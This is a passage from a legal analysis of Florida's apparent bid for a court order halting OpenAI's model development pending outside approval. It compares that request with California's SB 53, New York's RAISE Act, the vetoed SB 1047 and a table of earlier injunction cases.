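Florida's reliance on general law matters more because the two best-known state laws on advanced AI, in California and New York, do not create an approval system for it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above its computing threshold. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

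SB 53 requires a developer to explain in its plan how it uses outside evaluators, but not to wait for their consent or the state's. A company could publish a weak plan, follow it and begin training. The state's main power under the law is to punish companies that fail to publish, fail to report or break their published promises.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that replaced much of it with rules close to California's. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach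 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law does not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

A stricter California bill, SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. Before training a model it covered, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Independent auditors would later have checked compliance every year. The bill did not require developers to get permission before training, and Newsom vetoed it. China requires companies to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, but its 2023 rules exempt models that are still in development and not yet public.

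OpenAI can use this history to argue that Florida wants a judge to impose a system that legislators considered too strict or never proposed. Florida can reply that California's and New York's choices do not limit Florida law, and that consumer protection statutes use broad words like "unfair" because legislators can't foresee every dangerous practice. That reply is stronger as a case for stopping a particular unsafe practice than for creating a permit system. SB 53 needed pages of definitions to establish which models and companies it covered, and a court order imposing Florida's condition would have to define the same things.

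### How new the request is

The table compares Florida's condition with the main precedents and later suits. For cases that failed or are still open, it shows what the plaintiffs wanted.

| Case | Stops development? | Outside approval? | Before trial? | One developer or user? | General law? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's condition (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reported ruling |
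| *Heckler* (1984–85) | Yes, one field trial | Yes, federal review | Yes | Yes, after appeal | Yes | Granted, then narrowed |
| Large Hadron Collider (2008) | Stops an experiment | Safety studies first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dismissed |
| Ranbaxy (2012) | No, production | Yes, expert and FDA | Agreed without trial | Yes | No, drug law | Company accepted |
| Everalbum (2021) | Only by deleting models | No | Agreed without trial | Yes | Yes | Company accepted |
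| Rite Aid (2023) | No, use | Not for the ban | Agreed without trial | Yes | Yes | Company accepted |
| Italy and ChatGPT (2023) | No, data use | Yes, regulator | Before final decision | Yes | Yes | Lifted in four weeks |
| *P.M. v. OpenAI* (2023) | Yes, commercial development | Yes | No known motion | No, Microsoft too | Yes | Plaintiffs withdrew |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025 ruling) | Only training on lyrics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
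| Ireland and X (2024) | Only training on some data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | X agreed to stop |
| Cologne and Meta (2025) | Only training on some data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Texas (2026) | No, release in Texas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No reported ruling |
| California (2026) | Possibly | None reported | None reported | Yes | Yes | No reported ruling |

Florida appears to be the first government to ask a court to stop a company from developing new AI models in general until an outsider approves its safeguards, and the first plaintiff of any kind to seek that before trial. An earlier filing could disprove this, since many lawsuits against AI companies get no press coverage. Florida's motion is not the first attempt to have a court halt AI development, because the *P.M.* plaintiffs asked for a freeze in 2023.

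No court is known to have stopped a company from developing AI models in general, before or after a trial. The order in *Heckler* matches Florida's condition on every feature in the table, but after the appeal it delayed only one field test on potatoes, while Florida wants to stop a leading company's main line of research.

The order would not be unlawful just because it is new, but OpenAI could cite *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). In that case, the US Supreme Court refused to let federal judges freeze a debtor's assets before judgment in an ordinary debt case, because courts had no tradition of doing so. The majority thought Congress should decide whether to create such a powerful new remedy. The decision does not bind Florida's courts, and FDUTPA gives them broad powers. But a Florida judge might share the majority's concern, especially since Texas has shown that a state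 can ask for outside approval of new models without stopping anyone from building them.
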